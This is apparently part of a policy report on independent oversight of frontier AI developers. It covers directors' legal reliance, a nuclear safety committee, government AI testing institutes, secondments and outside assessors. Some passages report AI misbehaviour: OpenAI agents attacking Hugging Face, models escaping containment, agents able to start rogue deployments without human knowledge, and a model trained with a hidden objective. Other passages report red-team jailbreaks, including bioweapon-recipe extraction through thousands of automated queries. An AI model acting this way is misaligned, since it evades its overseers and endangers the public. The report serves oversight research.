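Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, company directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees, board committees or outside experts. A director who accepts the chief scientist's view that a model is safe is therefore in much the same legal position as one who also pays an independent adviser to check it.

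The section is slightly stricter about relying on outside experts than on officers. For outside experts only, its wording requires that directors reasonably believe the matter falls within the expert's competence, and that someone selected the expert with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company after about two hours. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not studied the price properly. Directors also can't claim to rely on a report in good faith if they know of a good reason to doubt it. Someone who had read METR's objections to Anthropic's survey would have had such a reason.

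That gives directors an incentive not to ask for a second opinion. If they ask and hear that management's report is wrong, they have to act on the criticism or explain why not, whereas a director who never asks has only the report to rely on. A cautious lawyer might therefore see the adviser as a source of risk.

Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about their company's most serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. But a board can usually meet this duty with regular reports from management.

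A board that wants independent advice to be normal should require it in the committee's charter, for example before any release that crosses a capability threshold. Directors can then get that advice without showing distrust of the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees need a separate rule because section 141(e) is about directors, while the trustees' duties come from the trust agreement and trust law.

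### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of American nuclear reactors, has given independent technical advice for about seventy years. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, later named Fermi 1, near Detroit. The committee wrote a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, saying there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the letter from the public.

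Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring its reports on licence applications to be public, unless they contained classified information. The public could then learn when the experts were unconvinced. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow in Fermi 1 and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't show that the committee was right to object ten years earlier, because it had asked for better evidence and had not predicted that failure.

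The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over regulation in 1975. The committee advises its commissioners, who decide, and is separate from the NRC staff who review applications. An AI overseer could copy much of this:

| Feature | The reactor committee | A version for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 15 part-time experts, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms | Experts whom the board or trust appoints for terms that management can't shorten |
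| Staff | NRC employees who work for the committee | At least two full-time analysts who answer to the overseer |
| Access | The company's application, the NRC staff's assessment of it, and meetings with people from both | Draft safety reports, test records and meetings with the engineers |
| Letters | Public advice to the commissioners, to which individual members can add their disagreements | A letter before each major decision, which the overseer publishes with sensitive details removed |
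| Power | Advice only | Advice only, but the overseer must answer it in writing |

Fees from nuclear companies cover most of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but a company can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. Anthropic or OpenAI could pay for an overseer's staff on similar terms.

An AI overseer would find it harder to copy the staff review that the committee relies on than the committee itself. NRC engineers have usually spent months on a reactor application before the committee's members see it, so the members can concentrate on the weak points. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would receive only the developer's own analysis, so their advisers would also have to do part of the engineers' job. This is a reason to hire analysts before adding more eminent people.

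Reactors also change slowly. A committee can spend months reviewing a design that will run for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. A similar committee for AI would need to work from test results as they arrive and save its longest reviews for new dangers or new safeguards.

A law does not fully protect such a body. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. Some of these changes may save time on familiar designs, but the order also shows how much a committee's strength can depend on support that the law doesn't guarantee. Still, the committee kept its legal basis, which DeepMind's panel lacked.

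### How independent advice can still fail

An adviser can give a correct answer to a question that is too narrow. DeepMind's panel learned from its security test that outsiders would have trouble breaking into the company's systems, but the test could not have shown whether the company should have received the patients' records. An overseer who asks whether a developer followed its safety policy may get a truthful "yes" even if the policy sets the wrong threshold. The advisers' contract should let them widen the question, and the overseer should ask them at the end what else they would have examined if they had had another month.

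Documents can also arrive too late. Suppose an adviser needs ten working days to check a safety report and receives it two days before the vote. They can read the summary and perhaps find an inconsistency, but can't examine the test records or wait for replies from engineers. If the minutes then record that an independent expert reviewed the report, the overseer is worse off than with no adviser, because the other members will examine the report less carefully. A simple remedy is to start the ten days when the last essential document arrives, so that a late submission delays the decision. The overseer could shorten the period for an urgent security fix, but a competitor's launch date is a poor reason to do so.

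Advisers may also tell an overseer what it seems to want to hear. An adviser who depends on the overseer for the next contract may exaggerate small problems to look useful, or play down large ones if its members are clearly tired of conflict. Paying advisers a fixed fee for a fixed term, whatever they find, reduces both temptations.

An adviser's hope of work from the developer is harder to remove, because developers have far more money to spend. Suppose an overseer pays an adviser $50,000 for a review, and the adviser thinks a friendly report would raise their chance of a $1 million contract with the developer from 5% to 15%. That increase is worth $100,000 on average, twice the fee. The adviser could make the report friendlier without lying, by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt in a few close cases. Firms that already test models under contract to the developer start with this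 conflict of interest.

An overseer can bar advisers and their firms from working for the developer for two years after a review, and pay them enough to make up for the lost work. Some of the best people will still refuse. University researchers with secure jobs, retired engineers and security specialists from banks have less to lose from such a ban, though they may need help from someone who has recently worked with frontier models. If the only person who can answer a question hopes to work for the developer, the overseer can still hire them, as long as a colleague who doesn't hope to work there reads the same records and writes a separate opinion.

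## Recruiting and borrowing experts for government testing

Governments need the same scarce experts as boards and trusts, but many more of them. An adviser can judge a developer's test from its records, but a government tester also has to design and run tests. That work takes programmers, security researchers, biologists and people who have trained large models, many of whom could earn far more at a developer.

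### Staff, pay and budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than its American counterpart. The table's information on the British institute comes from its description of itself and a New York Times profile, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US figures come from IFP, a Washington think tank, and from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US centre. The staff numbers for the EU's AI Office come from a parliamentary answer in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

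| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | About 40 at most, judging by its budget | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Money | £66 million a year | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), more for senior leaders | Normally up to $195,200, more for some scientific posts | Contract grades that start a little above €4,000 a month, before allowances and free of national income tax |

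The US headcount is only an estimate. IFP estimates that the centre has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and that a technical employee's full cost is about $350,000 a year. That would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked.

The ordinary pay limits in London and Washington are almost the same. Many of the British staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". IFP expects the US centre to need special scientific posts for its senior researchers and team leads, because the normal limit is too low for them. Such posts would pay more than the normal limit allows, but still less than developers pay.

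The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the two enforcement units together. The European Commission expects to add about 40 people in 2027, but only some of them will be able to test a model, because its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also invites lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to apply.

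### Permanent posts and tours of duty

A government can get expertise in several ways, and most testing bodies use more than one:

| Route | Example | What the tester gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire at special pay | NIST's special scientific posts | Someone who remembers earlier models and promises | Their skills may go out of date |
| Fixed-term appointment | The EU AI Office's one-year contracts, extendable to six years | Recent experience | Staff may soon want a job with a developer they test |
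| Secondee | Staff on loan from a university or another agency | Expertise within weeks | They may share the lender's interests and assumptions |
| Part-time senior adviser | The UK institute's advisory board | Advice from people who would not join full-time | They have little time to examine records |
| Contracted tester | Scale AI's work with the US centre | More tests without more staff | The government may be unable to check the work |
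| Expert panel | The EU's 60-member scientific panel | Specialists in many fields | Members are part-time and rely on officials for information |

Britain and the US recruited from the industry early. According to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, their institutes made experience at frontier developers one of their main hiring targets. In less than three months, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience between them. After more than 100 days, the EU AI Office still had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser.

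Experience at a developer is useful, but total years of it can be a misleading hiring target, because ten former colleagues from one laboratory might have 50 years of experience between them and the same blind spots. The UK institute has recruited its leaders from several organisations. Its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, its interim director was the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

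The EU's hiring rules make it harder for the AI Office to recruit people from frontier developers. Applicants for its contracts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass an entrance test. Most frontier development takes place in the US and Britain, so these rules exclude many people with that experience. The office has still hired some strong researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and that two early hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists.

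Short appointments leave a testing body with fewer effective staff than its headcount suggests. If 40 testers each stay for two years, the body has to replace about 20 every year. If each newcomer needs six months to become useful, a quarter of the staff are learning the job at any time. Two-year appointments may still be better than none, because someone who left a developer last month knows things that a civil servant with ten years' service doesn't.

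### What the UK institute can find for itself

The UK institute has its own specialists, so it can look for problems that a developer has not reported. The New York Times describes four of the institute's researchers testing a chatbot that at first refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. They used a program to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

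The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Determined experts may be able to defeat any safeguard that developers currently use, so how much time and skill they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. If the same team needs six hours for one model and six weeks for the next, the safeguards have probably improved.

Its staff also measure what models can do, and in spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. They share such results with the developers, who try to fix the problems and report back. A tester with this kind of staff can then attack the new version itself instead of having to accept the developer's word that the fix worked.

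In-house skill is just as useful when a model does badly on a test. The institute warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can underestimate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A tester therefore needs money for computing as well as salaries, and staff who know to ask how much computing a developer's test used.

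The institute still needs developers' agreement to test a model before release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it, and no other government body outside the US, access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic could have refused access or allowed too little time for a serious test.

The developer also controls which version of the model testers see. To measure safeguards, testers need the version that customers will use, but to measure abilities, they need one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Knowing how the developer trained the model would also help, because some training rewards bad behaviour that a short test may miss. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive this information, while the institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be true if developers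 describe their methods in general but withhold the details.

### Why the US centre's findings stopped appearing

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the US centre has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. Borrowing these experts is sensible because an agency that works on chemical weapons will know more about them than a small AI centre does.

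Outsiders then stopped seeing the results. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials in June, discusses reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. The centre had also lost two directors. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

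Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Better pay for testers would not remove that risk, because a government can hire excellent testers and still leave the public, and most other overseers, with only the developer's account.

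### Hiring a company to build the tests

A government can also buy skills it lacks or partner with a company that has them. In February 2025, Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data, agreed to design tests with the US centre's predecessor. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that were unlikely to meet demand. Under the agreement, developers can have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

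That choice is a weakness, since developers with bad results have the most reason to keep them private. In June 2025, Meta also bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Since then, a frontier developer has owned almost half of a company that helps the government decide how to test frontier models.

A contractor's tests may be good. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a Scale benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. But the government needs at least a few specialists of its own to rerun part of such a test, read the model's answers and ask why the designers left something out, or it will defer to the contractor instead of the developer.

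### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has recruited 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office. Most work at universities, and they serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission. Candidates had to show that they were independent of AI providers. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked them to declare relevant jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years.

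Former employees of developers can join the panel, whose members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. Up to a fifth of the panel can come from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The panel can therefore include some people whom the AI Office's own contracts exclude.

The panel's members depend on the AI Office for much of their information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the member leading a task ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

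The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning about a model if a simple majority agrees. Members can prepare a warning without being asked, but the rules only provide pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members are unpaid for the work in which they are most independent of officials.

Setting up the panel took almost a year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates the call for candidates to June 2025 and the announcement of members to June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The questions covered every such incident and what each company had changed as a result.

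One member, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the UK institute's advisory board. The two bodies' conclusions may therefore be less independent of each other than they look.

### Who employs a secondee, and what they may work on

A secondee is an expert whom one organisation lends to another for a fixed time. The lender usually remains their employer and often keeps paying them, while the borrower directs their daily work. Secondment suits a government that can't match a researcher's salary or needs someone quickly, but the secondee may be reluctant to go against the lender's interests because the lender will decide their next promotion.

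The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years and for four at most. Ordinary companies cannot lend staff under it. Federal conflict-of-interest rules require borrowed staff to stay out of matters that would affect their home employer's finances. IFP considers these loans a stopgap that could not sustain even a small version of the US centre.

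The EU's equivalent is the seconded national expert, whose home employer is usually a national administration. Secondment could bring in a security specialist from a government agency, but few people in national administrations have trained a frontier model.

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer lending an employee to any of the three testing bodies. The UK institute's leaders include people who used to work for developers, according to the institute. The closest public examples come from other parts of the US government. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, who kept their jobs. The Tech Force programme, which began that December, lets managers take leave from partner companies, including OpenAI, to work for federal agencies. Neither scheme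 was set up to test frontier models.

Loans from nonprofits are better documented. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which got much of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics thought the fellows would bring their funder's concern with extreme risks into government and neglect more immediate harms. Horizon denied that funders influenced the fellows' work. But a secondee can bring along the lender's assumptions without being told to, because people usually choose employers whose views they already find reasonable.

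Recusal, or stepping aside from decisions that affect one's employer, works poorly for experts borrowed from developers. Suppose a tester borrows three people from each of four developers. When it tests one developer's model, that developer's three employees step aside. The other nine work for competitors, which would benefit from a bad result and from a close look at an unreleased model. If those nine also step aside, none of the borrowed experts can work on the test.

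Staff seconded from developers could still build general testing tools, train civil servants or explain how companies run their computer systems. The tester should choose the secondee, instead of accepting whoever the developer can spare, and the developer should not be able to recall secondees early or ask about their work. Secondees from universities and other agencies could work on particular models if neither they nor their laboratory receives money from the model's developer.

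A secondee also learns how the government tests models and could take that knowledge back to a developer. If they remember the government's private tasks, the developer could train its next model on similar ones, and the model would then pass without being any safer. A cooling-off period, perhaps of a year, should therefore bar secondees who return to a developer from preparing models for government tests until the tester has replaced the tasks they saw.

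Existing rules may not cover experts borrowed from developers. Britain's rules on jobs after government service generally exempt secondees who return to the employer that lent them and stay there for two years. This makes sense for a university lecturer, but it would also exempt an AI developer's employee who returns to the developer, which is the riskiest move.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

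The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long gone further than secondment by relying on engineers still employed by aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to its staff. From 2009, Boeing could choose and manage them through its own organisation, which the FAA supervised. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in that organisation, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people.

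The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

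In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in 2020 that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

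These employees had both expertise and information, so the FAA's main problem was that what they knew did not reach the agency. More FAA engineers would have helped in some cases but not all, since the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to a safety change involving the aircraft's rudder cables.

Delegation can still be reasonable. The FAA could not have inspected every part itself, and American airlines had an excellent safety record in the years when the agency delegated most of this work. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chose, banned managers from interfering with them, and gave them advisers at the FAA.

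A government AI tester delegates in a similar way when it asks a developer's engineers to run part of a test. It could choose those engineers itself and require them to report any bad result to a contact in government. It should also ask the developer to report every important change to the model after the test, as Boeing should have reported its changes to MCAS.

### Why skilled bank supervisors deferred

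Employing experts directly doesn't guarantee that they will challenge a company. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, studied why supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not done more before the financial crisis. He interviewed supervisors and other staff for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which the bank's president had requested. Many said that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful about getting them fixed.

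Many of these supervisors worked full-time inside the banks, understood finance and had a legal right to see records. But they relied on the banks' staff to help them find information, and didn't want to spoil those relationships. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Beim also found causes inside the New York Fed. Staff were afraid to speak up, and tried to learn what their managers thought before giving an opinion. Colleagues revised findings until everyone could accept them, which might leave little criticism. A skilled AI tester's findings could be weakened in the same way. If a red team finds a serious weakness, and three levels of managers each soften the wording to keep the developer cooperative, the final report may be no more critical than the developer's own.

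AI testers may face more pressure to be lenient than bank supervisors do, because banks can't refuse supervision. The UK institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to their next models, and it could lose that access if it publishes a harsh report. It has published unwelcome results anyway, which is some evidence that it resists this pressure. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell how often it resists.

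Beim recommended hiring people who would speak their minds and encouraging them to do it. The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months but denied that her finding was the reason. A court later dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

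In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of her secret recordings, in which some supervisors seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. The recordings cover only one team, and Beim's interviewees were explaining a failure afterwards, so neither source can show how common deference was. Together, though, they suggest that hiring outspoken experts is not enough if managers can remove the experts or their findings.

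### When developers hire the testers

Developers have recruited several people from government, and critics suspect the companies of buying influence. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) lists Christiano's appointment alongside other moves. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. The investor Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of a British government research agency to join Anthropic in September. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic. Few of these people tested models in government, so the list is stronger evidence of developers' interest in policy than of the loss of testers.

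Losing testers would leave the government with fewer people who could examine a model, which matters a great deal for a body with perhaps 40 staff. Those who stayed might also go easier on a company they hoped to join. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found a similar pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

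Other evidence points the opposite way. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. On the whole, those who later joined private law firms had been tougher in their government cases, perhaps because toughness showed future employers their skill. AI testers might also impress a developer by finding a flaw its own staff had missed. The effect of the prospect of an industry job may depend on whether the employer wants skill or leniency.

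Supporters of letting staff move between government and developers can cite the UK institute, which could hardly have hired its chief technology officer and chief scientist if it had barred people who had worked for a developer. Government staff who join a developer may also improve its safety work, because they know which mistakes government tests tend to find. As with trustees, a long ban on taking industry jobs afterward could deter good candidates.

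A limited ban seems better. US law bars senior bank examiners for a year from accepting pay from a bank they have recently examined, but lets them work elsewhere. A similar rule for AI testers would let them join a university, a nonprofit or a developer whose models they had not examined. The testing body would also have to take testers off a developer's models as soon as they began discussing a job there.

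Governments need separate rules for testers' investments, since shares in a frontier developer can be worth more than a tester would earn in a whole government career. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth about $4 billion. By May 2026 The New York Times put its likely value at $900 billion, and Hogarth called his decision "expensive". Few governments could ask every engineer they hire to make that sacrifice, but they can at least bar staff from testing a company's models until they sell their shares in it.

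## Commissioning outside assessors

A board or trust with no testers of its own can have an outside organisation run experiments on the developer's models, search the developer's records and interview its staff. Embedded assessors do this work inside the company, with access to its unreleased models, records or employees. Until now, developers have usually picked the assessors and negotiated the terms, so an overseer needs to know what those terms allowed before relying on an assessment.

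### Why access matters so much

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to rule out luck or differences in skill, but the result suggests that capable assessors may miss a serious problem if they have only a customer's access.

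Good assessors can also notice that evidence is missing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned to stay for two days. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A director without technical training could easily have read the incomplete set without realising that anything was missing.

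The three investigators still had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An overseer should therefore ask both how much evidence the developer handed over and how much of it a person checked.

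### METR's pilot with four developers

METR had tried a broader assessment earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to stop.

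The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on earlier contracts. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers also had to trust METR's judgment about which redactions to disclose.

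Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out, if it had not yet approved its private information for publication. This can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose assessments of ten companies would find serious problems at two, and one of those two withdraws. Readers then see nine assessments, one of which reports a serious problem, so the apparent rate is 11% instead of 20%. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but the public might not know if one had.

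METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out doubtful claims is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss for overseers, because a director would learn a lot from hearing that their company had the weakest monitoring of the four. METR could give each board a private ranking with the other companies' names removed.

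The Hugging Face investigators faced similar pressure. METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They said OpenAI's feedback had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from the redacted private information.

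### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted the evaluators to report incidents and to assess whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments and whether its models act as intended. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day.

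Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

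Faculty's parent company, Accenture, does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if Faculty's findings damaged Anthropic. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI is an advantage, and that knowledge may well help Faculty spot failures that a research laboratory would miss.

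On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no frontier developer as an owner, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

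### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and that no payment depends on the results. Separating payment from results removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an assessor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

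The strongest evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

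The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It is also much easier to repeat a smoke measurement than an investigation of a model. But an overseer could choose and pay assessors on the same terms as its own advisers, and occasionally ask a second assessor to redo part of the work.

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free access to models. Donations fund its work. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Even without fees, METR depends on developers to give it access again for future assessments.

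### Who controls what assessors publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. The contract terms were confidential, as was anything testers learned by using an unreleased model. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a tester with such a contract could not have published a finding that OpenAI refused to approve, or disclosed the terms that prevented it.

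In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more independence. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in its talks with some evaluators.

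Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide on their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. Evaluators with no existing relationship with Anthropic may be the most independent, but this policy would give them the least freedom. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

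Developers have reason to worry that an embedded evaluator might take a valuable training method to a competitor. That method might also explain why a model behaves badly, so an assessor can't always describe a danger without revealing something the company wants to protect.

The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer could protect secrets but would make it harder for staff to speak freely. The ban would also protect secrets, but it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make developers harder to compare.

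### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees

The same month, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part. According to thezvi, OpenAI said the reason was inappropriate sharing of information in connection with an outside safety collaboration.

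A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

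Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says the department did not, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking material to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about models that would be harder to monitor.

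Their letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make the remaining staff less willing to talk to an assessor. The three argue that nobody at OpenAI can know what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next. They asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of employee-like access.

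The committee could ask for those written rules without deciding who was right about the dismissals. It could also require management to notify it before dismissing anyone who deals with an assessor, so that it can hear from that person while they still work there. In this case, the three employees' account reached the overseers directly only after all of them had lost their jobs.

### OpenAI's November agreements

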